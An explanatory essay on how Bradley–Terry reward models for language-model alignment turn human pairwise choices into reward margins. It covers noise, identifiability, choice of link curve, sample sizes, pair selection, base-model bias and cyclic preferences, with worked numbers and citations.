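Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 73 of them choose A. The majority indicates the order. The 27 people who chose B add a clue that a unanimous vote would lack, because they suggest that the two answers are fairly close. The Bradley–Terry model turns this clue into a number. If people choose y over y′ with probability p, we can solve the formula p = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) for the margin:

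r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = log(p / (1 − p)).

The right-hand side is the log-odds of p. A probability of 73% gives a margin of 1, 90% gives 2.2 and 99% gives 4.6.

If people never made errors or disagreed, p would be 1 for every pair with a better answer. The log-odds would then be infinite, and the choices would reveal only the order of the answers. Skalse and colleagues prove a version of this for sequences of actions. They show that, with unlimited data, comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise reveal more about the reward than noiseless ones, but warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) also finds that if preferences contain no noise, the usual model may fail to identify a reward that leads to the right behaviour.

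### Where the noise comes from

Sun and colleagues explain the formula's assumptions about labellers. Every answer has a true reward. Each labeller adds a personal bias to the reward of each answer and picks the answer with the higher total. The choice is random only because the developer draws the labeller at random. If the biases independently follow a lopsided bell curve called the Gumbel distribution, the difference between two biases follows the logistic curve, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula. If the biases follow a normal distribution, we get the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 model, which replaces σ with the cumulative normal curve Φ. The same formulas can describe one person whose judgment varies from day to day.

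The randomness can also come from the way a developer builds the data set. Pukdee and colleagues consider a developer who draws the winning answers from one source and the losing answers, independently, from another. The Bradley–Terry model then fits perfectly, and an answer's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in the first source to its probability in the second. Suppose the winning answers come from a strong model that writes A 30% of the time, the losing answers come from a weak model that writes A 10% of the time, and both models write B 20% of the time. A's reward is log 3, or about 1.1, and B's is 0. These rewards come from the two models' probabilities, not from how strongly anyone prefers A to B.

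### Which differences the choices determine

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the margin, so comparisons fix the rewards only up to a separate constant for each prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises developers to test a reward model on new comparisons and on its effects in use, and not to read its raw score as an absolute utility.

DPO uses the free constant to avoid summing over every possible answer. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the formula for the reward contains β · log Z(x), which would require that sum. This term is the same for both answers, so it cancels from the margin between their rewards.

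Even within a prompt, the choices determine the margin between two answers only if a chain of comparisons links them. Suppose labellers compare A with B and C with D, but never compare A or B with C or D. We can then add the same number to the scores of both C and D without changing the predictions for either compared pair. Comparing B with C would connect the comparison graph, and we could add up the margins along the chain to find the margin between A and D. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that, on a connected graph, the choice probabilities fix all the scores once we set one convention, such as requiring them to sum to zero.

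Comparisons between answers to different prompts would link the prompts too. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only answers to the same prompt. But a labeller asked whether a medical answer is better than a birthday poem would need a standard that applies to both, and the resulting scale would depend on the standard they used.

### When an answer never loses

A connected graph is enough if we know the probabilities, but not if we have to estimate them from a finite number of choices. The person in the earlier example chose A over B, B over C, and A over C. Scores of (3, 2, 1) gave an average loss of 0.25. Scores of (30, 20, 10) reduce it to 0.00003, and (300, 200, 100) reduce it further. Widening the gaps between the scores always lowers the loss, so no set of scores is best.

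In 1957, the mathematician Lester Ford gave the exact condition under which a best set of scores exists and is unique, except that we can add the same constant to every score. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states the condition using a graph of the answers, with an arrow from y to y′ if anyone ever chose y over y′. The condition holds if and only if the graph is strongly connected, which means that we can follow arrows from every answer to every other.

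Suppose 10 people judge each pair. A beats B by 7 to 3, and both beat C by 10 to 0. Because C never wins, its estimated score falls without limit. The estimated margin between A and B is still finite, at log(7/3), or about 0.85. If C had won even once against A or B, all the margins would be finite.

Developers can't guarantee this by choosing the pairs well, because they can check Ford's condition only after seeing the results, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives a graph-based procedure for analysing data sets that fail this condition. The problem also affects DPO. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* argues that DPO's loss can have several minimisers, only one of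 which has the required linear relationship to the true reward.

The usual remedy is to penalise large scores or, equivalently, to assume beforehand that they are unlikely. Fang and colleagues note that such a penalty guarantees a unique estimate whatever the outcomes. But the estimates then depend partly on the penalty. If one person chooses A over B once, adding 0.1 times the square of the margin to the loss gives an estimated margin of 1.2, while adding 0.01 times the square gives 2.8.

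### How much depends on the curve

Suppose A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. Under the logistic curve, each margin is log 19, or about 2.94. The margin between A and C is then 5.89, so C beats A 0.28% of the time. Under the normal curve, a 95% win rate corresponds to a margin of 1.645. Doubling it gives 3.29, so C beats A only 0.05% of the time.

A third possibility is that people make errors equally often on every pair, however far apart the answers are. C would then beat A 5% of the time, just as B does, and the choices would contain no information about the sizes of the differences. We can infer those sizes only if errors become rarer as the difference grows and we know how quickly. The table shows how often C should beat A under each assumption.

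| Win rate of A over B, and of B over C | Logistic | Normal | Constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30.8% | 30.6% | 40% |
| 75% | 10.0% | 8.9% | 25% |
| 95% | 0.28% | 0.05% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.010% | 0.0002% | 1% |

The logistic and normal curves give nearly the same probabilities for close contests but different ones for lopsided contests. Direct comparisons of A and C could distinguish the two curves, but it would take many. In 10,000 comparisons, we would expect C to win about 28 times under the logistic curve and 5 times under the normal curve.

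Pairs in which one option almost always wins are a problem even if the logistic curve is right. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) considers two models trained on the same data. One predicts that A beats B 99.99% of the time and the other 98.01%, and both predict that B beats C 2% of the time. The formula then implies that A beats C 99.5% of the time under the first model and about 50% under the second. A difference of about 2 percentage points on a pair in the data leads to a difference of about 49 points on a pair outside it.

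#### Learning the curve from the data

The margin between A and C must equal the margin between A and B plus the margin between B and C, so choice frequencies can show that a curve is wrong. Suppose the true curve is logistic, with margins of 1 between A and B and between B and C. People then choose A over B 73.1% of the time, B over C 73.1% of the time, and A over C 88.1% of the time. If we convert these percentages with the normal curve instead, the first two margins are 0.616 each and add up to 1.232, but the margin between A and C is 1.179.

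Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, uses this additivity to identify rewards without knowing the curve, assuming only that choice probabilities depend on the margin through some fixed increasing curve. If each prompt has at least three answers, so that there are margins to add, and the comparisons cover a rich enough range of margins, then multiplying every margin by the same constant is the only transformation that keeps them additive. The choices therefore determine the rewards up to one scale shared by all prompts and an added constant for each prompt.

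*Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) used simulations to compare the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes a logistic curve, with an estimator that learns the curve from the data. The Bradley–Terry estimates usually had less bias when the noise was logistic, but more when it wasn't. Even with the wrong curve, the estimated effects of the items' features stayed unbiased, possibly because every comparison contributed to those few numbers.

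Kallus's assumption is still strong, because it applies the same curve to every pair. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, stress that without any assumption about the noise, choice probabilities don't even reveal the order of the utilities. Suppose 60% of people like x better than y by 1 unit, and 40% like y better than x by 4 units. Most people choose x, so the Bradley–Terry model would give x the higher reward, but the average utility of y is higher by 1 unit.

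### Reward scale and noise scale

We can make the amount of noise explicit by dividing the margin by a temperature T, so that the probability of choosing y over y′ is σ((r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) / T). A higher T makes choices noisier. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that doubling T has the same effect as halving every difference in reward. If people label a pair correctly 90% of the time, either change lowers that to 75%.

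Choices therefore can't separate the size of a difference in reward from how carefully people judge it. A careful labeller with T = 0.5 who sees a difference of 1 and a careless labeller with T = 2 who sees a difference of 4 both choose the better answer 88% of the time. The standard model sets T to 1 for everyone, so reward is measured in units of the labellers' noise. Knox and colleagues leave the temperature out of their formula because rescaling the reward has the same effect.

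A single T for all comparisons would affect only the overall scale of the rewards, and developers can adjust for that. Kallus, for example, sets a fixed limit on how far the trained model may drift from the reference model, instead of fixing β, the strength of the penalty for drifting. Doubling all the rewards then doesn't change the result.

Noise is a more serious problem if it varies between questions. Suppose one medical answer is much better than another, but labellers find the subject hard and choose the better answer only 60% of the time. They also slightly prefer neatly formatted answers to messy ones, and since formatting is easy to see, they choose the neat answer 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry margins are 0.4 for the medical difference and 2.9 for the formatting, so reinforcement learning would give the formatting about seven times as much weight.

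Some methods try to estimate the noise as well. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) describes a person by the weights they give to several rewards and by a temperature. Multiplying the weights and the temperature by the same number changes no choice probability, so the method requires the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1. If the comparisons vary enough, the weights and temperature can then have unique values, but only because the method defines everyone's weights to have the same total.

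### Two questions about a single answer

A Gaussian reward model gives each answer a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, which represents how much people's opinions of it vary. The probability that people choose y over y′ is

Φ( (r − r′) / √(s² + s′²) ),

where r′ and s′ belong to y′. The model could in principle distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that some people love and others hate. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that comparisons alone don't identify the means and standard deviations. Adding a constant to every mean leaves the formula unchanged, and so does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. Means of 2 and 1 with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8 give the first answer an 84% chance of winning. So do means of 20 and 10 with standard deviations of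 6 and 8.

Their solution is to add two questions about each answer on its own, such as whether it is acceptable and whether it is good. Each question asks if the answer's reward exceeds a fixed threshold, τ₁ for the first and τ₂ for the second, with τ₁ below τ₂. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the normal curve that correspond to the shares of people who say yes. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁.

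With the thresholds at 0 and 1, if 84% of people call an answer acceptable and 16% call it good, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is −1, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. If the shares for a second answer are 69% and 31%, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is −0.5. Its mean is also 0.5, but its standard deviation is 1, so opinions of it vary twice as much.

Because the thresholds are the same for every prompt, they also fix the constant for each prompt that comparisons leave undetermined. The unit of reward becomes the gap between "acceptable" and "good". This works only if people apply those words by the same standard to a poem as to a medical answer, and if opinions follow a normal distribution.

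Fang and colleagues tested the method on four data sets in which labellers often disagreed, and it consistently outperformed the alternatives at predicting preferences and training language models. But existing data sets rarely contain judgments of single answers, so in these tests the anchor labels that set the scale came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges.

### Asking how strong a preference is

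Developers can also collect more than a winner from each comparison. For example, Whitfill and Slocum's labellers stated amounts of money. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) describes generalised Bradley–Terry models in which a labeller can give any number from −1 to 1, where 1 is the strongest preference for the first answer. A single label of this kind contains some information about the size of the difference in reward, but to use it, the developer must replace the noise curve with an assumption about how labellers' numbers relate to such differences.

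Response times are another source, because people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. In the example from *Time Will Tell*, the 40% who strongly preferred y would choose faster than the 60% who slightly preferred x. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if most people choose x, and choices of y are not too much faster, then x has the higher average utility whatever the distribution of the noise. They assume only that a larger difference in utility leads to a faster choice.

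*ResponseRank* applies the idea to reward models. It sorts comparisons from fastest to slowest within similar groups, such as one labeller's comparisons, because some people are slower than others overall. It then trains the model to give the faster comparisons in each group larger margins. In simulations, it matched the standard method with 61–83% as much data. Shuffling the response times removed this advantage, so the advantage came from the information in them.

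### One label per pair

The log-odds formula needs p, the probability that people choose one answer over the other. The data used to rank chatbots with the Bradley–Terry model come close to supplying it. Sun and colleagues cite a public leaderboard with 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. But in a typical data set for reward models, each answer appears in only one comparison. The comparison graph then consists of separate pairs, each with one winner and one loser, so if every answer had its own free score, the fitted margin in every pair would be infinite.

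A reward model produces finite margins by treating similar pairs as repeats of the same comparison. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has an accurate answer and a charming but inaccurate one. One person judges each pair, and the accurate answer wins 900 times. A model whose features capture only accuracy and charm will set the margin at log(900/100), or about 2.2, for every prompt.

This is correct if 90% of people would choose the accurate answer on each prompt. But perhaps 99% would choose it on half of the prompts and 81% on the other half, which would make the true margins 4.6 and 1.5. Or perhaps everyone would choose the accurate answer on 900 prompts and the charming one on the other 100. In that case no labeller is uncertain, and the 10% that the model treats as noise is variation between prompts that its features don't capture. With one label per pair, all three possibilities can produce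 the same data. If the developer adds features that distinguish the 100 prompts from the rest, the margins will grow even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Pukdee and colleagues show that, in general, training adjusts the scores to bring the predicted probabilities as close as possible to the true ones, on average over the pairs that the developer collects. With unlimited data, it recovers those probabilities if a true reward exists and the model is flexible enough to represent it. *ResponseRank* states that, with finite data, standard RLHF relies entirely on generalisation between comparisons to learn the strength of a preference.

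Collecting several labels for each pair would measure p more directly, but this is uncommon. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed the share of labellers who preferred each answer, and discarded most of the comparisons in one data set because only one person had judged each of them. A few extra labels don't help much. Two labels can only give a share of 0, one half or 1, so the estimated margin is either zero or infinite. Even if 100 people judge a pair and 90 prefer the same answer, the 95% confidence interval for p runs from about 84% to 96%, which corresponds to a margin between 1.7 and 3.2.

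## How many comparisons does a learned reward model need?

If a reward model had to estimate a separate score for every answer, a typical preference data set would be much too small. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025, the published version of their 2024 paper) notes that developers often have only N/2 comparisons for N answers. Estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. For 100,000 answers, that is roughly 1.2 million comparisons, and the developer would have 50,000. Just connecting the answers in one comparison graph would take 99,999.

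A reward model can be learned from fewer comparisons because it computes every score from features, using the same weights for all answers. A comparison between two answers about South African politics changes those weights, so it also changes the score of an answer about gardening that nobody has compared with anything. The developer only has to estimate the weights, whose number doesn't grow with the number of possible answers. How many comparisons this takes depends on which rewards the model can represent and which pairs people judge.

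In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) prove a result of this kind for a simplified case where every answer is either good or bad and labellers never make mistakes. The developer sees batches of k answers with the good ones marked, and must then pick a good answer from new batches. The number of batches needed depends on the "alignment dimension" of the class of rewards, a relative of the VC dimension. This is the largest number of pairs of answers such that, for every way of choosing one answer from each pair, some reward in the class makes the chosen answers good and the others bad. No number of batches suffices if the dimension is infinite, but if it is finite, the number that suffices grows roughly in proportion to the dimension and to k². The total number of possible answers doesn't appear in the result.

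### Linear rewards

For a linear reward w · φ(x, y) with fixed features, the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing y over y′ is σ(w · z), where z = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′). This is logistic regression, and its large-sample behaviour is well known.

With a single feature, n comparisons determine its weight with a standard error of about

1 / √(n · p(1 − p) · z²),

where p is the probability of choosing the first answer. If the true weight is 1 and the answers in each pair differ by 1 unit, p is 73% and 1,000 comparisons give a standard error of 0.07. If they differ by only 0.1 units, the standard error rises to 0.63, because such similar answers reveal little about the feature. Very lopsided pairs are also uninformative, since p(1 − p) is close to zero.

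With d features, the errors in the weights add up. If p is about the same for every pair, the average squared error in the margin, on new pairs like those in the data, is about

d / (n · p(1 − p)).

With d features and n comparisons, the mean squared error in the margin is 4d/n when the options are evenly matched and larger when one is strongly favored. Twice as many features therefore require twice as many comparisons for the same accuracy, and halving the typical error requires four times as many. Under the general bound for lotteries, halving the error required about a million times as many. This rate is much better because we have assumed the exact form of both the reward and the noise.

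### Neural networks

Sun and colleagues prove a rate for nonlinear rewards. They assume that a fixed embedding turns each prompt and answer into d numbers between 0 and 1, that the true reward is a function of these numbers, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. The choice probabilities must vary smoothly with the embedding, and a constant s measures how smoothly. A second constant, α, is larger when pairs on which people almost all agree are rarer. The network must have a suitable size, and training must come close to the lowest loss the network can reach.

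Under these assumptions, their Theorem 2.2 bounds the error in the predicted probabilities, measured by a version of the KL divergence. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks in proportion to

n^(−(1 + α)s / ((1 + α)s + d)).

The number of comparisons needed rises steeply with the dimension d. If s is 2 and α is 1, halving this quantity requires multiplying the number of comparisons by about 11 when d is 10, and by about 67 million when d is 100. When d is 4,096, as in the smaller LLaMA model, the factor is 2^1,025, a number with 309 digits.

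Reward models with thousands of features work, so this worst case can't be typical. The rewards that people's choices reflect may depend on only a few combinations of features, or be close to linear in them. The theorem assumes only smoothness, so it also covers rewards that depend on all 4,096 numbers in complicated ways. It also takes the embedding as given, whereas developers usually train the embedding along with the rest of the model.

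A corollary converts an error in probability into an error in the margin by dividing it by p(1 − p). That divisor is 0.25 when each answer wins half the time and 0.0099 when one answer wins 99% of the time, so the same small error in probability produces an error in the margin about 25 times as large for the lopsided pair. Sun and colleagues conclude that labellers should compare answers that are fairly close in reward.

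### Margin and connectivity

A developer who only wants the right order can tolerate errors in the estimated margin. If the true margin between two answers is 2, any estimate above 0 ranks them correctly. Pukdee and colleagues use this to bound a reward model's accuracy, defined as the share of test pairs it ranks in the same order as the true reward. The bound depends on the size of the true margins and on what they call connectivity.

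Connectivity measures how well the compared pairs can expose differences between rewards. Take any two rewards f and g that the model could represent, and calculate

(average squared difference between their margins on the compared pairs) / (variance of f − g across the test answers to a prompt).

The connectivity, λ, is the smallest value of this ratio over all choices of f and g. If λ is close to zero, two reward functions can give nearly the same predictions for every pair in the data and still differ on the test answers.

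For instance, suppose a reward is linear in accuracy and brevity. Across the test answers, the two features are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, but the answers in each training pair differ by 1 unit of accuracy and only 0.1 units of brevity. Two rewards that differ only in the weight on brevity then give a ratio of 0.01. If the answers in each training pair had the same brevity, λ would be 0 and the choices wouldn't identify the weight on brevity.

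When every answer has its own score, connectivity is a property of the comparison graph. With four answers to one prompt, λ is 2.67 if people compare all six pairs equally often, 0.78 if they compare only neighbours in a chain, and 0 if the graph is in two pieces. The chain is enough to identify the scores, as the last section explained, but errors accumulate along it.

Theorem 6.7 states that, with high probability,

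average squared error in the margin ≤ constant · (complexity of the class) / λ.

The theorem assumes that the scores are bounded, that the class contains the true reward, and that the data follow the Bradley–Terry model; the next section covers data that don't. The complexity term measures how well the class can fit random labels on the n compared pairs, and it typically shrinks like 1/√n. At this rate, offsetting a reduction in λ from 1 to 0.01 would take 10,000 times as many comparisons. The exact calculation for linear rewards gives only 100 times as many, so the general bound can be very pessimistic.

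Theorem 6.8 turns the error into a guarantee about order. For any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true margin of at least k) − constant · (complexity of the class) / (k² · λ).

We count every pair with a margin below k as wrongly ordered. A pair with a larger margin can be in the wrong order only if its error exceeds k, and the share of pairs with errors that large is at most the average squared error divided by k². For example, if 90% of test pairs have a margin of at least 0.5, 70% have a margin of at least 1, and the average squared error is 0.05, then k = 0.5 guarantees an accuracy of at least 90% − 0.05/0.5² = 70%, and k = 1 guarantees at least 70% − 0.05/1² = 65%. We can use whichever k gives the higher guarantee.

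Large margins thus make the order easier to learn, while the close contests that Sun and colleagues recommend make the size of the difference easier to learn. When one answer nearly always wins, a few labels are enough to tell which is better, but estimating by how much takes a great many.

#### Tests on artificial and real data

Pukdee and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data, with 16 items and a true reward computed by a small neural network. In one experiment, they kept the order of the items but spaced their scores evenly, which enlarged the smallest margins. Accuracy rose, especially with few comparisons, and the gain was largest for the pairs that had been closest. In another, they changed which items appeared as losers. Choosing almost only very bad or very good losers lowered the connectivity. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but it could also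 be poor when connectivity was high, and raising connectivity didn't help when the margins were too small.

They then trained four linear rewards on fixed features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each using 10,000 pairs from a different public data set. They tested all four on pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
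|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The same number of comparisons gave accuracies 8 percentage points apart, depending on where the pairs came from. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrate on safety, and their low connectivity to general instructions is consistent with their lower accuracy. SHP has the highest connectivity, but UltraFeedback has larger margins and higher accuracy. However, four data sets are a weak test of a theory with two explanatory quantities. Contrary to the theory, PKU-SafeRLHF has slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF despite being lower on both quantities, though the difference in accuracy could be chance.

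The test labels came from another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. An accuracy of 82.2% therefore measures agreement with that model, which may share some of its errors with the rewards being tested.

The margins in the table are also learned, since nobody knows the true ones, and they look far too large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 9 means that people choose the better answer 99.99% of the time. The likely cause is overfitting, because the Llama model supplies 4,096 features and each reward therefore has fewer than three comparisons per weight. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that with two labels per weight, a linear rule has an even chance of fitting random labels perfectly. Once the fit is perfect or nearly perfect, the scores can keep moving apart, as the last section showed. Ten thousand comparisons were evidently enough to learn much of the order, but we can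 probably learn little about anyone's preferences from the sizes of these differences.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Generating an answer is much cheaper than paying someone to judge it, so a developer can generate many answers to each prompt and label only the most informative pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* works out which pairs those are for DPO. It measures success by the penalised objective, and shows that for large n the trained model falls short of the best possible score by an amount proportional to

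tr(I · Σ⁻¹) / n.

Σ measures how much the labelled pairs vary in each direction of feature space, and I measures how much an error in each direction harms the trained model. The trace, tr, adds up the contributions from all directions. Up to constant factors, the formula is an upper bound on DPO's shortfall and a lower bound on the average shortfall of any method that uses the same pairs. The bounds apply to linear and smooth nonlinear rewards, provided that the Bradley–Terry model holds and the pairs vary in every direction that matters.

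Suppose accuracy and brevity matter equally, and each pair differs by 1 unit in only one of them. If 99% of the pairs differ in accuracy and 1% in brevity, the trace is 1/0.99 + 1/0.01, or about 101. If the pairs are split evenly, it is 1/0.5 + 1/0.5, or 4. The 99-to-1 split therefore needs about 25 times as many comparisons as the even split for the same result.

The best design depends on the true reward, which the developer doesn't know, so the method uses the reference model's parameters instead. In simulations, this did nearly as well as the ideal design. The usual practice of drawing both answers from the reference model did badly and barely improved with more comparisons, because it kept pairing the same few likely answers. In a test on HH-RLHF, the method selected 80,400 of 160,800 pairs. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a model trained on those pairs won more often than one trained on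 an arbitrary half.

A developer can also choose pairs during training. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, estimate the uncertainty in the reward model's last layer and use it to choose which pairs to label next. Some pairs compare the best answer so far with other strong answers, and others are the ones whose outcome is hardest to predict. They report better results from the same number of labels, but their language model had only 70 million parameters.

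#### Pairs from the best of N

Another common method is to generate N answers to a prompt, have a labeller or a reward model pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, analyse what a reward model learns from such pairs. The case with an exact solution is one where the losing answer is a fresh draw from the same source. Let F(y) be the share of the source's answers that are no better than y. If no single answer is common, the learned margin between y and y′ is approximately

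(N − 1) · log(F(y) / F(y′)).

If y is at the 90th percentile and y′ at the 45th, the margin is 0.7 when N is 2 and 10.4 when N is 16. The answers rank the same in both cases, but the size of the margin depends on the developer's choice of N.

A larger N widens the margins but lowers the connectivity, because the winners are nearly always excellent and so the data contain few comparisons among middling answers. On artificial data, large N was better with few pairs, but N = 2 was at least as good with 8,192 or more. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, and small N never outperformed large N.

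A reward model picked the best answers in that experiment, so the apparent fourfold saving in labels leaves out the comparisons a person would need to make. Pukdee and colleagues suggest that a person could find the best of N answers with about log₂ N pairwise comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, not the number of comparisons. A knockout among 16 answers has 4 rounds and 15 comparisons, so 2,048 such pairs would require 30,720 human comparisons, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 they replace. The method saves labels only if people can pick the best of 16 at a glance, which may be possible for images but is unlikely for long texts.

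The source of the answers also affects accuracy. The margin between two answers in the formula is larger when more of the source's answers fall between them in quality. In a test on safety data, adding low-scoring answers to the source improved accuracy, probably because it put more answers between the harmful and the acceptable ones. Adding high-scoring answers reduced accuracy substantially.

### How large the data sets are

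The HH-RLHF training set of 160,800 pairs was large when Anthropic released it in 2022. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained their reward models on 26 million of them. One of these models supplied the rewards for Rufus-Air, and another supplied the test labels in the table above.

Most of the 26 million labels don't record a human choice. In the first stage, which covered about 1 million pairs, people checked some labels, and language models labelled other pairs using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered and relabelled the remaining pairs without human involvement. Machine labels can improve coverage by applying people's expressed preferences to many new texts. But if the labelling models get a preference wrong, additional labels from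 them will repeat the error.

The larger data set produced better models. The previous Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on about 80,000 pairs, averaged 69.1 on seven benchmarks. A new one of the same size averaged 79.3, and even a new model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 70.9. But the new models were also built on different language models, and Liu and colleagues found that both the number of pairs and their careful selection contributed to the gain.

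### Same comparisons, different rewards

Reward models trained on the same comparisons can score new answers differently, which wouldn't happen if the comparisons determined the reward. For *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data set of about 50,000 pairs. In each of four test sets, the ten scores for a typical answer had a variance of more than 3.8, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. The difference in score between preferred and rejected answers also varied from model to model, so the models didn't differ only in their zero points.

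The ten models in this experiment gave different scores because training stopped early, so the differences are weaker evidence about the data than they seem. The models shared one frozen language model and differed only in a last layer of 2,048 weights. With fixed features and 50,000 comparisons, there is normally a single best set of weights, and all ten training runs would have found it if they had run to completion. Stopping early leaves the starting values largely intact in directions that the comparisons barely constrain. Developers also stop training early, so their models' scores also depend partly on the starting values.

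*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports a milder effect from retraining a reward model with five random seeds. The model's overall benchmark score varied by only about 0.011, but its score on Ties, a part of the benchmark that tests subtle differences between answers, varied by 0.072.

The base model, the language model a developer turns into a reward model, has a more systematic influence. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used ten leading reward models to score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama did so for words about individual achievement and choice, such as "freedom". On average, the ten highest-scoring words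 included no achievement words for the Gemma models and more than two for the Llama models. Differences among the top scores matter because best-of-N and reinforcement learning select for high-scoring answers.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a small Gemma model and a small Llama model, using the same comparisons and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another source, more data reduced the final gap, as expected of estimation error, but removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs. Models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. Two public models trained with a method that preserves more of the base model differed strikingly even after more than 630,000 pairs.

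The comparisons presumably contained little about whether love is greater than freedom, so the reward model kept the base model's existing tendencies. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found a related effect with full-length answers. Reward models ranked text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models did, even after the analysis separated the models by training data. Average accuracy hardly reflects such disagreements, because the models agree on the kinds of pairs that benchmarks contain and disagree on questions that few labellers saw. Christian and colleagues note that the Gemma and Llama models perform similarly on a standard benchmark.

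### Asking for a number

The number of comparisons needed depends on what the reward model is for. Suppose a developer wants to estimate the margins of a linear reward with 4,096 fixed features to within about half a point, on new pairs like those in the data. Setting 4d/n equal to 0.5² gives about 65,000 comparisons if the contests are nearly even. The number rises to about 156,000 if the typical margin is 2. These figures assume that the features capture everything the labellers care about and that the Bradley–Terry model is right. If either assumption fails, the weights will converge to something other than the true reward, however many comparisons the developer collects.

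If a reward model only needs to rank answers, 10,000 well-chosen comparisons can be enough for it to order correctly about four in five pairs like those it was trained on. Beyond that, measuring is the best way to find out how many are needed, because the constants in the theorems are unknown or far too pessimistic. The developer can train on a quarter, half and all of the comparisons, and test each model against fresh human labels from the intended use. If accuracy is still rising with more data, more of the same pairs will help. If it has levelled off, the developer needs different pairs or better features. A cheap way to find different pairs is to train reward models from two or three base models and label the answers on which they disagree.

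Reinforcement learning is the hardest case to plan for. It moves the language model towards answers that score unusually high and may be unlike any in the data. The relevant test pairs are made up of answers the trained model will write, so the developer can't calculate the connectivity to them, or how many comparisons they require, before training begins.

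## What does a reward model learn when the choices form cycles?

The sample sizes in the last section assume that some reward function fits the way people choose. If people tend to choose A over B, B over C and C over A, no reward function fits, however many comparisons we collect. The choices can still identify a cyclic preference, like the one over points on a clock face, because Chambers and colleagues don't require transitivity in their recovery theorem. But a developer can't represent that preference with a reward function, because the cycle would require r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which would make r(A) greater than itself.

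### The two-thirds cycle

Suppose people choose A over B two-thirds of the time, B over C two-thirds of the time, and C over A two-thirds of the time. Each of these probabilities has log-odds of log 2, or about 0.69. If the Bradley–Terry model held, the three log-odds would be margins, and margins cancel around a loop:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

The log-odds in this example add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. Dong and colleagues call this total the cycle sum. If it isn't zero, no reward can reproduce all three probabilities.

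Training still returns scores. Each answer wins one match-up and loses the other by the same amount, so if people compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. The model then predicts 50% for every pair, and its average loss is 0.693. A model that knew the true probabilities would have a loss of 0.637. The difference is the KL divergence between a two-thirds chance and an even one:

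(2/3) · log((2/3) / (1/2)) + (1/3) · log((1/3) / (1/2)) ≈ 0.057 nats per comparison.

(A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms.) This is a small part of the loss, but it is all that a reward model could learn from the choices.

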